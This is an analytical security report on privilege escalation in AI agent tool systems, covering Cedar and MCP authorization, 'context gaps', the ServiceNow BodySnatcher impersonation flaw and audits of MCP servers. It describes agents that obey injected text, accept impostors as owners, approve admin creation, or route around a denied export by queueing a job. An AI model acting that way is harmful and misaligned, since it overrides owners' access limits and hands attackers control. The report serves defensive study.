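# Privilege escalation through context-dependent access policies in AI agent tool systems

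## How an agent's tool call is authorized, and what a context gap is

Privilege escalation means gaining access that the owners of a computer system meant to withhold. Usually a bug, a design flaw or a careless setting makes it possible. It can also happen when every access check returns the correct answer, if that answer depends on circumstances that the person asking can change.

AI agents are open to this second kind of escalation. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is an operation such as issuing a refund, reading a file or sending a message, and the agent uses it by making a tool call, which is a structured request to run it. Companies put access policies in front of their tools, and many of these policies depend on the context of a request as well as on who makes it. The context can include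 the time of day, the channel through which the request came, or the session it belongs to. The same call can be allowed at noon from a staff application and refused at midnight from a chat window, so anyone who is refused has a reason to look for a way to make the call under the conditions that allow it.

### One tool call, from request to result

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article by two scientists at Amazon Web Services about its service for running agents, uses an online retailer's customer service agent as its running example. Suppose that John, who works for the retailer, asks the agent to refund a customer $120. The model produces text that names a refund tool and specifies the order and the amount. This text has no effect until an orchestrator, the ordinary program around the model, turns it into a tool call and sends it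 on with a credential that identifies John.

The call then arrives at a gateway in front of the tools. The gateway is the enforcement point, where a decision takes effect. It passes the call's details to a policy engine, a program that checks a request against a set of rules and returns allow or deny. If the engine returns allow, the gateway forwards the call, the tool pays the customer, and the result goes back to the model as more text. If it returns deny, the tool never receives the call.

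AWS puts the check at the gateway because it treats the model as untrusted. A prompt instruction to keep refunds small can fail when the model makes a mistake or when hostile text misleads it. Checks inside each tool are more reliable, but they are spread across many programs, which makes them hard to audit. A gateway gives auditors one place to look. However, it covers only the traffic that goes through it, so its rules don't apply to requests that reach the refund tool by another route.

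The request that reaches the engine has four parts. The documentation of Cedar, an open-source authorization language that began at Amazon, condenses them into one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" The principal is the user, service account or agent in whose name the request comes. The action is the operation, the resource is the thing it operates on, and the context holds every other fact on which the decision depends, such as the time, the channel or the arguments of the call. One can write the engine as a function:

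D(principal, action, resource, context) = allow or deny

AWS's tutorial *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule for a case like John's. The requirement, in English, is that only John may process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. But the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so John's $120 refund passes and a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The mistake is harmless in a tutorial, but it is a common way for an engine to apply a rule correctly and still produce a result the rule's owner didn't want.

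The source of the facts in the context matters as much as the rule. AWS points out that a customer's tier (gold, platinum) comes from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, comparing the system's clock with an order date supplied in the tool call. If the model supplies a wrong date, the engine applies the rule correctly to a false fact, and the refund goes through unless the tool looks up the real date.

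### Roles, attributes and the order of rules

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator assigns people to roles and attaches permissions to the roles, so a manager can open one set of files and an analyst another. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants access based on any recorded characteristic of the requester, the resource or the surroundings. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), the standard description, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The hospital doesn't have to list the nurses or the records individually, and a new nurse practitioner gains access as soon as it records her post and department.

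RBAC is poorly suited to conditions such as location or recent training, because each combination of conditions needs its own role, leading to a "role explosion". ABAC policies can use such conditions directly. Hu and colleagues call the time, the place and the current threat level "environment conditions"; in the four-part request above, they belong to the context. Their guide also distinguishes authentication, which establishes that the requester is who they claim to be, from authorization, which decides whether that requester may perform the requested action.

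An engine with many rules needs a way to combine them. Cedar evaluates every rule against the request. If any forbid rule matches, Cedar denies the request ("forbid overrides permit"). If no forbid rule matches but a permit rule does, it allows the request. If no rule matches, it denies the request ("default deny"). In Cedar's worked example, one rule permits a user called Jane to take any action on a certain holiday photo. The owner has tagged the photo as private, and another rule forbids everyone but the owner to view private photos. Jane's request to view the photo matches both rules, so Cedar denies it.

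Cedar's designers wanted policies that people can read. Only a permit rule can grant access, so readers need to understand what the rules contain but need not worry about what they leave out. A forbid rule overrides every permit, including any added later. If a rule produces an error during evaluation, the engine skips it. The designers chose this so that adding one faulty rule to a hundred sound ones would not lock everybody out. But the engine also skips a faulty forbid rule, and a permit may then allow a request that the rule was meant to block, unless the application reads the error report that Cedar returns with each decision.

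### Tokens, scopes and the Model Context Protocol

The credential sent with a tool call is usually an access token, a string that an authorization server issues after the user logs in and consents. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". The program that receives the token checks that it is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026). The application the user works in, called the host, runs a separate client for each connection. Each client communicates with exactly one server, a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. The current version, released on 28 July (Model Context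 Protocol maintainers, 2026), no longer keeps a session between calls. It also puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the body. The header doesn't include the arguments, so the gateway must still read the body to apply a rule about the size of a refund.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers servers that clients reach over the web; a server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment. A web server that follows the specification returns error code 401 when a token is missing or invalid and 403 when the token lacks a scope, and it must reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different server. Even with full compliance, a scope such as "files:write"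 does not by itself determine which file the agent may write, when, or for whom. A policy engine makes those decisions, if the operator has one.

### Escalation and the confused deputy

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two classic forms of escalation: vertical, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers, and horizontal, in which a user gains access to the resources of another user of the same rank. The retailer's agent could commit vertical escalation by issuing a refund above the limit for John's position, or horizontal escalation by looking up one customer's data while serving another.

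Often the requester never gains greater powers but gets a program that already has them to use them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The name dates from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in SYSX so that it could store statistics on its own use there. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

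Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output to a file of the customer's choosing was correct when written but became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and banning all writes to SYSX would have blocked people who had a right to write there. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer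 who had no capability for the billing records could not give it one.

### What a context gap is

The Tymshare operating system applied its rule correctly and the company lost its billing data. The notation above allows a general description of such cases. Call what a permitted tool call brings about its effect, whatever request led to it. Call any step that changes the context of a request a move: waiting, switching to another channel, or delegating the task to another program. Suppose that principal p wants an effect E, and that the direct request for it fails:

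D(p, a, r, c) = deny

A context gap exists if p can make a chain of moves, each open to p, that ends in some request with

D(p′, a′, r′, c′) = allow

and this request also gives p the effect E. After waiting or a change of channel, p′ is still p. After delegation, p′ is somebody else. The engine computes D for one request at a time, so every value it returns along the chain can agree with the policy.

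A company might have two rules for exporting files. A contractor may export from the public folder during office hours. A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, may export from any folder at night, when it makes backups and reports. Two principals, two folders and two times of day give eight combinations.

| Principal | Folder | Time | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
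| Contractor | Public | Office hours | Allow | Contractor's rule |
| Contractor | Public | Night | Deny | No rule permits it |
| Contractor | Restricted | Office hours | Deny | No rule permits it |
| Contractor | Restricted | Night | Deny | No rule permits it |
| Service account | Public | Office hours | Deny | No rule permits it |
| Service account | Public | Night | Allow | Service account's rule |
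| Service account | Restricted | Office hours | Deny | No rule permits it |
| Service account | Restricted | Night | Allow | Service account's rule |

An auditor would find nothing wrong with the table. Three combinations pass, five fail, and the contractor cannot export a restricted file at any hour. But the company also lets contractors queue jobs for the service account to run overnight, and the output goes to whoever queued the job. At 3 p.m. the contractor asks for the restricted folder, and the engine denies the request. The contractor then queues a job to export the folder, which the engine allows because queueing is a different action with its own permit. When the service account runs the job at 2 a.m., the request has the service account as its principal and night as its context. The engine allows this combination, which is the last row of the table, and the contractor receives the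 files.

All five denials in the table are what Cedar calls implicit denials, meaning that no rule permits the request. An explicit rule forbidding contractors to export restricted files would override any permit, but it would not block the request at two in the morning, because that request does not name a contractor. Forbidding the service account to export restricted files would close the gap but also stop the nightly backups. The contractor's job differs from a legitimate backup in who queued it, and the request does not include that information. A remedy that requires both the service account and the contractor to have permission needs the request to identify who queued the job.

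Not every such chain is a fault. If a contractor is refused the public folder at ten in the evening and exports it at nine the next morning, the chain fits the definition, but it is what the company intended. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to write down an invariant, a property that must hold in every context, such as "no contractor ever obtains a restricted file". The two export rules do not contain this statement. A reader may infer it from the three rows in which the contractor fails to get something, but the engine does not use it. Once the company has written it down, somebody can search for chains that violate it. The search grows quickly because every further yes-or-no fact in the context doubles the table. Ten more such facts would turn its eight rows into 8,192, not counting the possible moves between them.

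A context gap is broader than a confused deputy. The service account in the example is a deputy in Hardy's sense, but a person who gets past a strict check by switching to a laxer channel uses no deputy. A context gap also differs from escalation by agents. Ji and colleagues say an agent escalates when it takes an action τ outside T_q, the smallest set of actions that the user's query q requires. That definition covers an agent that does more than its user wanted, but not the contractor's case. If the query is "get me the restricted files", then queueing the job belongs to T_q, and nothing on the way counts as escalation. The definition compares an agent's actions with what the user wants, while a context gap concerns what the owner withholds from the user. Their definition is also hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, T_q is usually not known in advance.

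### What agents add

A patient contractor could have used the job queue without any AI. Agents make it more likely that someone will find this route, and that they will find it by accident.

When a call is refused, a conventional program stops or reports an error, but an agent receives the refusal as text and continues planning. AWS begins its article with the premise, which it does not measure, that agents "find multiple ways to solve problems". Suppose the contractor asks an agent for last quarter's figures without knowing that they are in the restricted folder. The export fails, so the agent uses another tool to queue it as a job. The contractor receives the figures the next day, unaware that anything irregular happened. Ji and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. That assumption seems too generous for an audit of context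 gaps.

When a token lacks a required scope, the 403 response in MCP should name that scope, and the specification recommends that a client acting for a user then request a new token that includes it. This is sensible because it lets an agent start with few permissions and ask for more as it needs them. It also makes the user's consent at that moment the main check on whether a refusal leads to a token with more permissions.

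Hostile input is the better-known problem. An agent reads emails, web pages and the results of its own tool calls, and someone can plant instructions in any of these, which is known as prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and recommends treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy". Like Hardy's compiler, which could not keep its two authorities apart, a model cannot reliably separate the person it works for from the text it reads. The Tymshare engineers could respond to the compiler's problem by adding a system call, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix, according to the agency's remarks in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

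Ji and colleagues tried this on a simulated smart home, where the agent could open the front door for owners but not for guests, who could leave messages. The researchers combined an owner's harmless request to read the guests' messages with text from a guest that told the agent to open the door. They found the attack highly feasible even though the model had been specially trained to resist such text. The guest has what this report calls a context gap, because a message the guest is allowed to leave can bring the guest's request into a session that runs with the owner's authority.

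Agents also tend to hold broader credentials than the people who use them, because operators find it convenient to run one agent under one powerful account for many users. SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback* describes an older form of this pattern, in which automation scripts run under a privileged service account and accept parameters from users with fewer rights. The article claims that people exploit this frequently but gives no figures, and its author works for BeyondTrust, which sells software to address the problem.

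An agent that starts with narrow permissions may gain broader ones. Under the specification, an MCP client that asks for an additional scope also requests its old scopes again, so that earlier work does not break. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that agents may keep working long after the user's initial interaction with them and may need further privileges as they work. An agent that could only read files in the morning might also be able to write and send them by the afternoon, and it then reads the next incoming email with all of those permissions. In the contractor's company, if an agent ran at night under the service account, the contractor would only have to ask the agent and would not need the job queue.

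## ServiceNow: a chat channel that accepted weaker proof of identity

The request from the contractor's overnight job correctly named the service account it ran under, but a request can also name someone who had no part in it. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found such a case on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that large organizations use for IT support and other internal work. A stranger who knew an employee's email address could send requests that the platform treated as the employee's own. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is publicly listed as CVE-2025-12420.

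### How the login and the chat channel established identity

Employees normally reach ServiceNow through a web login, which many organizations protect with single sign-on (SSO) and multi-factor authentication (MFA). With SSO, employees log in to their employer's identity service, and other applications rely on that login. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

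Employees can also use ServiceNow through its chatbot, Virtual Agent. They can message it from Slack or Microsoft Teams to order hardware or file a support ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. According to AppOmni, each outside integration has a configuration record, called a provider, that governs two checks. The first verifies that a message comes from the integration, and it can rely on a fixed secret that works as the integration's password. The second identifies the ServiceNow user who wrote the message. If the provider uses auto-linking, ServiceNow looks for a user whose email address matches the one sent with the message, and from then on treats the sender as that user.

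Matching email addresses can be reasonable. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* presents it as a way to authenticate people who write from Slack or Teams. Its sample script reads the address from a field Microsoft uses for a person's login name. Here, the employee has already logged in to Teams, and Microsoft supplies the address.

The flaw came with Now Assist AI Agents, the application that added AI agents to the platform. Its new providers, meant for outside AI agents that communicate with ServiceNow's own, had two faults. They used the same secret on every customer's copy of the platform, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer where the providers were active. Their linking step also accepted whatever email address the sender put in the message, with no second factor. The secret alone was of little use to an outsider, because Virtual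 Agent still treated its holder as unauthenticated, but the linking step let the outsider be identified as a specific employee by supplying that employee's email address.

Every later permission check used that name. Suppose an outsider o wants to do something only an administrator v may do. The engine would deny D(o, a, r, c), but after the linking step it receives D(v, a, r, c), which it correctly allows. Authorization worked as designed on an identity that authentication should have rejected. A change of channel usually leaves the principal unchanged, but here it replaced the outsider with the administrator in the request.

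Sentry, a service that developers use to track software errors, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-22146). When an SSO login used the email address of an existing account, Sentry asked for confirmation before linking the login to that account. The code checked that the account was genuine but not that the person confirming owned it. The fix added a single comparison between that person and the account. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, describes four solutions by such agents that checked only whether somebody was logged in. A reviewer can easily miss this mistake because the code does contain an identity check, and it passes for every legitimate user.

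### What the AI agents added

AppOmni judged that the impersonation was of limited use by itself. Ordinary Virtual Agent conversations follow "topics", workflows that developers define in advance, such as filing a ticket. The worst use Costello describes at this stage was sending human support staff a misleading message in an employee's name. The replies went to a preset address, so the impostor could not read them.

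AI agents greatly expanded what could be reached through the chat channel. ServiceNow had built a separate interface that let outside agents call its own agents, and using it required a ServiceNow account. After login, the interface converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. Costello found that a message sent straight to Virtual Agent could reach the same topic without that login, which is a second difference between channels in this case. The agent only had to be active, and the calling user only had to have permission to use it. The channel did not need the Now Assist feature switched on, although this had generally been thought necessary outside testing.

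ServiceNow shipped every customer of the application a sample agent for managing records. One of the agent's tools could create a record in any table, including those that hold user accounts and role assignments. Costello showed that an outsider with no credentials could use this agent to obtain a working administrator account, and with it access to whatever the organization kept on the platform.

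The agent acted with the impersonated administrator's authority. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the platform first checks whether the invoking user may start the agent and then runs the agent under a configured identity. One option is to run it as the invoking user, and ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* warns that the agent then inherits all of that user's roles unless an administrator restricts them. ServiceNow notes that an agent's access lists control who can start it, not what it does afterwards. Hardy's compiler used its own authority on a customer's behalf, whereas the ServiceNow agent used the administrator's authority because the platform had mistaken the attacker for the administrator.

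As a safeguard, the record-creation tool also ran in supervised mode, in which a human must approve each sensitive step. But the request for approval went into the same conversation, and the platform accepted the impostor's approval as the administrator's. An approval step can catch an agent that misunderstood its user, but it can't stop an impostor when the approval comes through the same channel that admitted them.

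### Dates, versions and later findings

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow patched most of the instances it hosts (an instance is one customer's copy of the platform) on 30 October, and according to AppOmni emailed its customers the same day. The public advisory followed on 12 January 2026, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) records. These are the version numbers that AppOmni gives:

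| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in MITRE's vulnerability catalogue, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists affected versions of Now Assist AI Agents starting at 5.0.26. It rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a label that fits the powerful agents better than the failed identity check. AppOmni told customers on ServiceNow's cloud that they need do nothing, but according to the entry, ServiceNow also supplied updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations", so these customers have reason to check their versions.

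ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the patch, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also listed no exploitation in its assessment of 14 January 2026. This is somewhat less reassuring than usual, because the logs would probably have recorded an impostor's actions under the victim's name. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, and it does not estimate how many instances were exposed.

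Another ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2026-6875, could let an outsider run code on the platform. A threat intelligence firm reported attacks that used it, but ServiceNow said it had seen no sign of them on the instances it hosts (The Hacker News, *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution*, 2026). In June 2026, somebody apparently abused a faulty ServiceNow interface to reach customer data (Fadilpašić, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, 2026). The company disclosed little about that incident, so it is hard to compare with BodySnatcher.

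### Which fix addresses which fault

The linking step accepted an email address as proof of identity. The surrounding design made this flaw much worse by exposing agents with broad powers through the same channel. Each available remedy addresses either the weak identity check or the access to those agents.

| Remedy | Who applies it | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the shared secret | ServiceNow (done) | Outsiders who knew the old secret | Linking by email address, for anyone who obtains the new secret |
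| Require MFA when linking accounts | Customer | The proof of identity | What an agent may do for a genuine user |
| Remove the record-management agent | ServiceNow (done) | The most powerful sample agent | Equally powerful agents that customers build |
| Restrict the agent's roles (role masking) | Customer | How much of the user's authority an agent receives | Impersonation, within the remaining roles |
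| Review new agents and switch off unused ones | Customer | How many agents an impostor could reach | Impersonation, and the agents still in use |

AppOmni calls ServiceNow's two measures "point-in-time fixes". They ended this particular attack, but the combination that allowed it can return in a customer's own configuration. MFA at the linking step would have stopped the attack before any agent was involved, even if the attacker held the secret. ServiceNow already offered such a check for the text-message version of Virtual Agent, and its instructions show administrators how to require a verification question and MFA before linking an account. Costello warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the MFA challenge. ServiceNow did not explain in the catalogue entry what else its update changed, so it may have strengthened the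 linking step as well.

In related research, AppOmni demonstrated an attack on ServiceNow's agents that better proof of identity would not have prevented. A user with few rights could leave text in a data field that a more privileged user's agent would later read. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents to change records or raise someone's privileges. According to CyberScoop, the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on, and the default settings made it easier by grouping agents into teams and letting them discover one another. ServiceNow called the behaviour intentional and clarified its documentation. MFA does not address this attack because every user in it is who they claim to be. The relevant controls are limits on what agents may do and which agents may call each other.

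### Matching the strength of authentication to the action

Testers knew about weak alternative channels long before AI agents. An older edition of the testing guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes a test called *Testing for Weaker authentication in alternative channel (OTG-AUTHN-010)*. It gives the example of a website with a secure login and a mobile version whose password recovery is weaker. It also mentions call centres, where staff may check a caller's identity less strictly than the website does. The tester lists every channel that shares the same accounts, records what each one allows in a grid, and compares how they check identity.

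The reason for the comparison fits in one line. Let K(E) be the set of channels through which somebody can obtain an effect E, and let s(k) be the strength of authentication on channel k. An attacker chooses the easiest channel, so the protection that E really has is

S(E) = the smallest s(k) among all k in K(E)

If the owner requires strength R(E), then s(k) must be at least R(E) on every channel in K(E). Creating an administrator account through ServiceNow's web login might have required SSO and MFA, but the chat channel lowered S(E) to knowledge of an email address and a secret shared by all customers. S(E) can even drop to no proof of identity at all, as with Model Context Protocol servers that execute calls without identifying the caller.

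In some channels, the strength of the identity check varies because the model itself decides whether to accept a claimed identity. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel they had been using, the agent compared user IDs and rejected the impersonation. When they opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted them as the owner and complied with requests to delete files and hand over administrator access. The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so that it can compare IDs in any channel. That would help, but the check would still depend on the model following its instructions.

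OWASP recommends making all channels equally secure, which is simple to state and audit but stricter than the inequality requires. An employee who orders a keyboard through Slack hardly needs MFA, and organizations adopt chat channels so that people don't have to log in. If the requirement is attached to the action instead, a weak channel can remain as long as it leads only to harmless actions. But this depends on someone knowing K(E). ServiceNow's customers had good reason to think their agents could not be reached from channels where nobody had deployed them, and they could not open the internal topic in ServiceNow's design tool to check, so a grid of the channels they knew about would have omitted this one.

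The check can instead take place where the action happens, which makes a complete list of channels less important. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out a standard way to do this. The access token records how and when the user logged in. If the login was too weak or too old for the requested operation, the resource server refuses the request and returns the requirement, such as a login within the last five minutes. The client sends the user back to log in that way, obtains a new token and repeats the request. Renewing a token does not reset the recorded login time, so an old login cannot pass for a recent one. Bertocci and Campbell also caution that authentication methods do not form one absolute ranking. Where two methods are hard to rank, the owner can list the ones acceptable for E and refuse all others.

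A rule that only users with a recent MFA login may create administrators would have stopped the ServiceNow request from the chat channel, whichever internal topic it passed through. The request's context has to include the login method, and the identity service has to supply it, because an impostor who can supply an email address could also supply a false login record. The user also has to be present to log in again. If an agent works overnight while its owner is away, the owner must either grant the authority in advance or let the task wait until morning.

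## Model Context Protocol servers that keep an authorization but not the caller

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers don't record who sent a request, unlike ServiceNow's chat channel, which recorded the wrong person. Once somebody has logged in, these servers run tool calls for anyone who sends them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They used a program they built to check the code of 6,137 servers for it.

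An MCP server holds the credentials for the systems behind it, such as a Slack workspace or a database. Those systems receive requests from the server and cannot tell which person or agent started them, so only the server can check the caller. In an ordinary web application, the program the user logs in to sends the user's identity with each request. An agent's request comes from a language model, often one that another company runs, and developers cannot rely on the model to keep track of the user or report the user's identity accurately. Huang and colleagues think this is why many developers have the user log in once and then store the result. Storing it also spares the user a prompt at every step of the agent's work.

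### One permission, two callers

Suppose that Ana and Ben can both reach an MCP server that reads Slack messages. Ana belongs to a private channel and Ben does not. Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which servers handle authorization, and they give Ben different results:

| Event | No check | One check, cached for everyone | Check bound to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for the channel's messages | Runs with the server's own access | Server asks for a login | Server asks for a login |
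| Ana asks, and logs in if necessary | Runs with the server's own access | Runs with Ana's permission | Runs with Ana's permission |
| Ben asks again | Runs with the server's own access | Runs with Ana's permission | Server asks Ben to log in |

With the cached check, Ana's login produces a token that the server keeps in memory or in a file. When Ben asks again, the server uses Ana's token. Slack correctly allows the request because Ana is allowed to read the channel. Ben never sees her password or token, and Slack's logs show only Ana's account. If Ben had logged in as himself, Slack would have refused the request.

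The server should compute D(p, a, r, c), with the caller as the principal p. Instead it ignores p and decides from the action, the resource and a context that includes whether anyone has logged in. Ben therefore has a context gap, and he only has to wait for Ana to change the context by logging in. The server is also a confused deputy, since it uses Ana's authority on Ben's behalf. The caller-bound check closes this gap but doesn't settle whether Ana's own login should still count a month later.

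### How MCPAuthChecker examines a server

MCPAuthChecker, a three-phase program by Huang and colleagues, is designed to check whether each tool call that reaches a sensitive operation is authorized for the caller who sent it. Searching for login code would not find the fault, because a server that caches its authorization check still has login code.

The first phase finds where a server starts executing a tool call. MCP servers have no standard starting point. Some developers mark a function as a tool, others pass it to a registration routine, and others build the list of tools while the server is running. MCPAuthChecker uses CodeQL, a system for querying the structure of program code, to trace how values move through the server and recognize seven styles of registration. It then produces a list of tools with the function that handles each one.

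The second phase follows each of these functions through every other function it can reach. Along each path, MCPAuthChecker records the server's type of authorization, whether the check happens once or at every call, and whether the check depends on the caller. It also marks sensitive operations, such as running a system command, changing a file, contacting an outside service or controlling a device. If a path reaches a sensitive operation on stored authorization alone, the program treats the path as lacking a proper check.

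Code alone doesn't always show whose login a stored value represents. The third phase therefore starts the server and makes real tool calls, but only for tools whose code contains some authorization logic. If a sensitive operation succeeds without a login prompt, the tool can run on existing authorization. Huang and colleagues do not describe repeating the test call under a second identity. Without a second identity, a server that recognizes a returning caller would respond the same way as one that ignores who is calling, so the second phase has to distinguish them.

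The researchers measured accuracy by manually checking the program's output on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. Recall is the share of real cases that the program found.

| Component | Recall, Python | Recall, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positive rate, Python | False positive rate, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 94.08% | 100.00% | 7.40% | 8.04% |
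| Detecting authorization | 92.30% | 90.10% | 4.20% | 4.80% |
| Detecting sensitive capabilities | 94.00% | 96.00% | 9.00% | 8.00% |

The second row matters most. If it means MCPAuthChecker misses almost one in ten genuine checks, some servers look less secure than they are. The paper gives no accuracy figure for its final verdicts on servers, although its main result is a count of those verdicts.

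### What the counts support

Huang and colleagues judged 2,846 of the 6,137 servers insecure, or 46.4%. They took the servers from two existing collections of public projects. Most are obscure: 5,246 fall in the lowest popularity band, with no more than 50 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers sorted the insecure ones under three labels, which do not match the three patterns exactly. Adding up their figures for each category of server gives these totals:

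| Label | Meaning | Servers | Share of classified servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Correct check at every call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| AuthNone | No check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| AuthCache | One check, with the result stored locally and reused | 242 | 4.5% |
| AuthRuntime | Checks while running, but relies on state in memory or covers only some calls | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The three insecure groups add up to 3,160, more than the 2,846 insecure servers, so some servers must fall into more than one group. The secure and insecure servers total 5,400, and the paper does not account for the other 737. If MCPAuthChecker could not classify those, 52.7% of the servers it did classify are insecure.

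Developer tools are insecure about as often as servers overall, at 52% compared with 52.7% when unclassified servers are excluded from both figures. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite the 52% rate for one of their main claims, that developer tools are particularly concerning. These tools deserve attention instead because they make up about two-thirds of the collection and a single one often combines several powerful operations, such as running commands and editing files.

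The counts don't support the abstract's further claim that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization. Even if every AuthRuntime server reused an earlier login, AuthRuntime and AuthCache together would cover at most 1,881 servers, about 35% of those classified. The real number is probably lower, because AuthRuntime also includes servers that check some calls but not others. The study shows that missing or unreliable checks are common, but it doesn't establish how many servers would let Ben use Ana's login.

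One server ran commands in Git, a version-control program, without checking the caller or the input, so anyone who could call it could run other programs with the server's privileges. Some servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing logged in at startup with powerful credentials and used them for every caller.

The researchers also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects with over 1,000 stars each and found that eight had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The developers of two replied that others had already reported similar faults, which were listed in the public vulnerability catalogue. A third project had fixed the fault in its latest release. The other five were still going through disclosure when the paper came out, and one project's maintainers had worked with the researchers to test a fix. Huang and colleagues could not report every insecure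 server at once, so they are contacting maintainers in stages.

Eight out of 87 is about 9%. In the main collection, 43 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars (65%) were insecure. The two rates come from different samples and use different criteria. The 9% covers faults that could give an attacker control of a machine, while the 65% covers any tool without a reliable check.

### Servers with only one possible caller

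If Ana runs a server on her own laptop and only her AI application can reach it, the server has no other callers. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers work this way, with the application starting the server as a local process and communicating with it through standard input and output (stdio). MCP has stdio servers take their credentials from the environment, so a server that reads a Slack token at startup and uses it for every call complies with the specification, even though it also fits the description of AuthCache.

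MCPAuthChecker sends its test calls through a proxy that makes local and web servers look alike, and the study's results do not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send calls to the server remotely, but nobody can do that to a stdio server unless someone has exposed it. The researchers also tested only copies on their own machines, so they could not see whether the operator of a real server had put a gateway with its own login in front of it. The 46.4% is therefore best read as the share of published server code that would be unsafe with several callers, not as an estimate of how many running servers a stranger could misuse.

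A server written for one caller can later acquire others. Huang and colleagues point out that several agents, scripts or applications on one computer often share a server, and the kind of proxy they used for testing can also make a local server reachable over a network. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that other programs on the machine may be able to reach a local server, and that a malicious web page can sometimes do so through the user's browser. It recommends stdio, which limits access to the client that started the server. For local servers that use HTTP, it recommends requiring a token or restricting access in some other way.

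Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate for servers with remote callers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines that index internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, contacted each one, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, the standard protocol through which a user grants a program limited access. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

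Missing checks are common among servers that strangers can reach, but they often expose very little. Zhou and colleagues sampled the open servers at random and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

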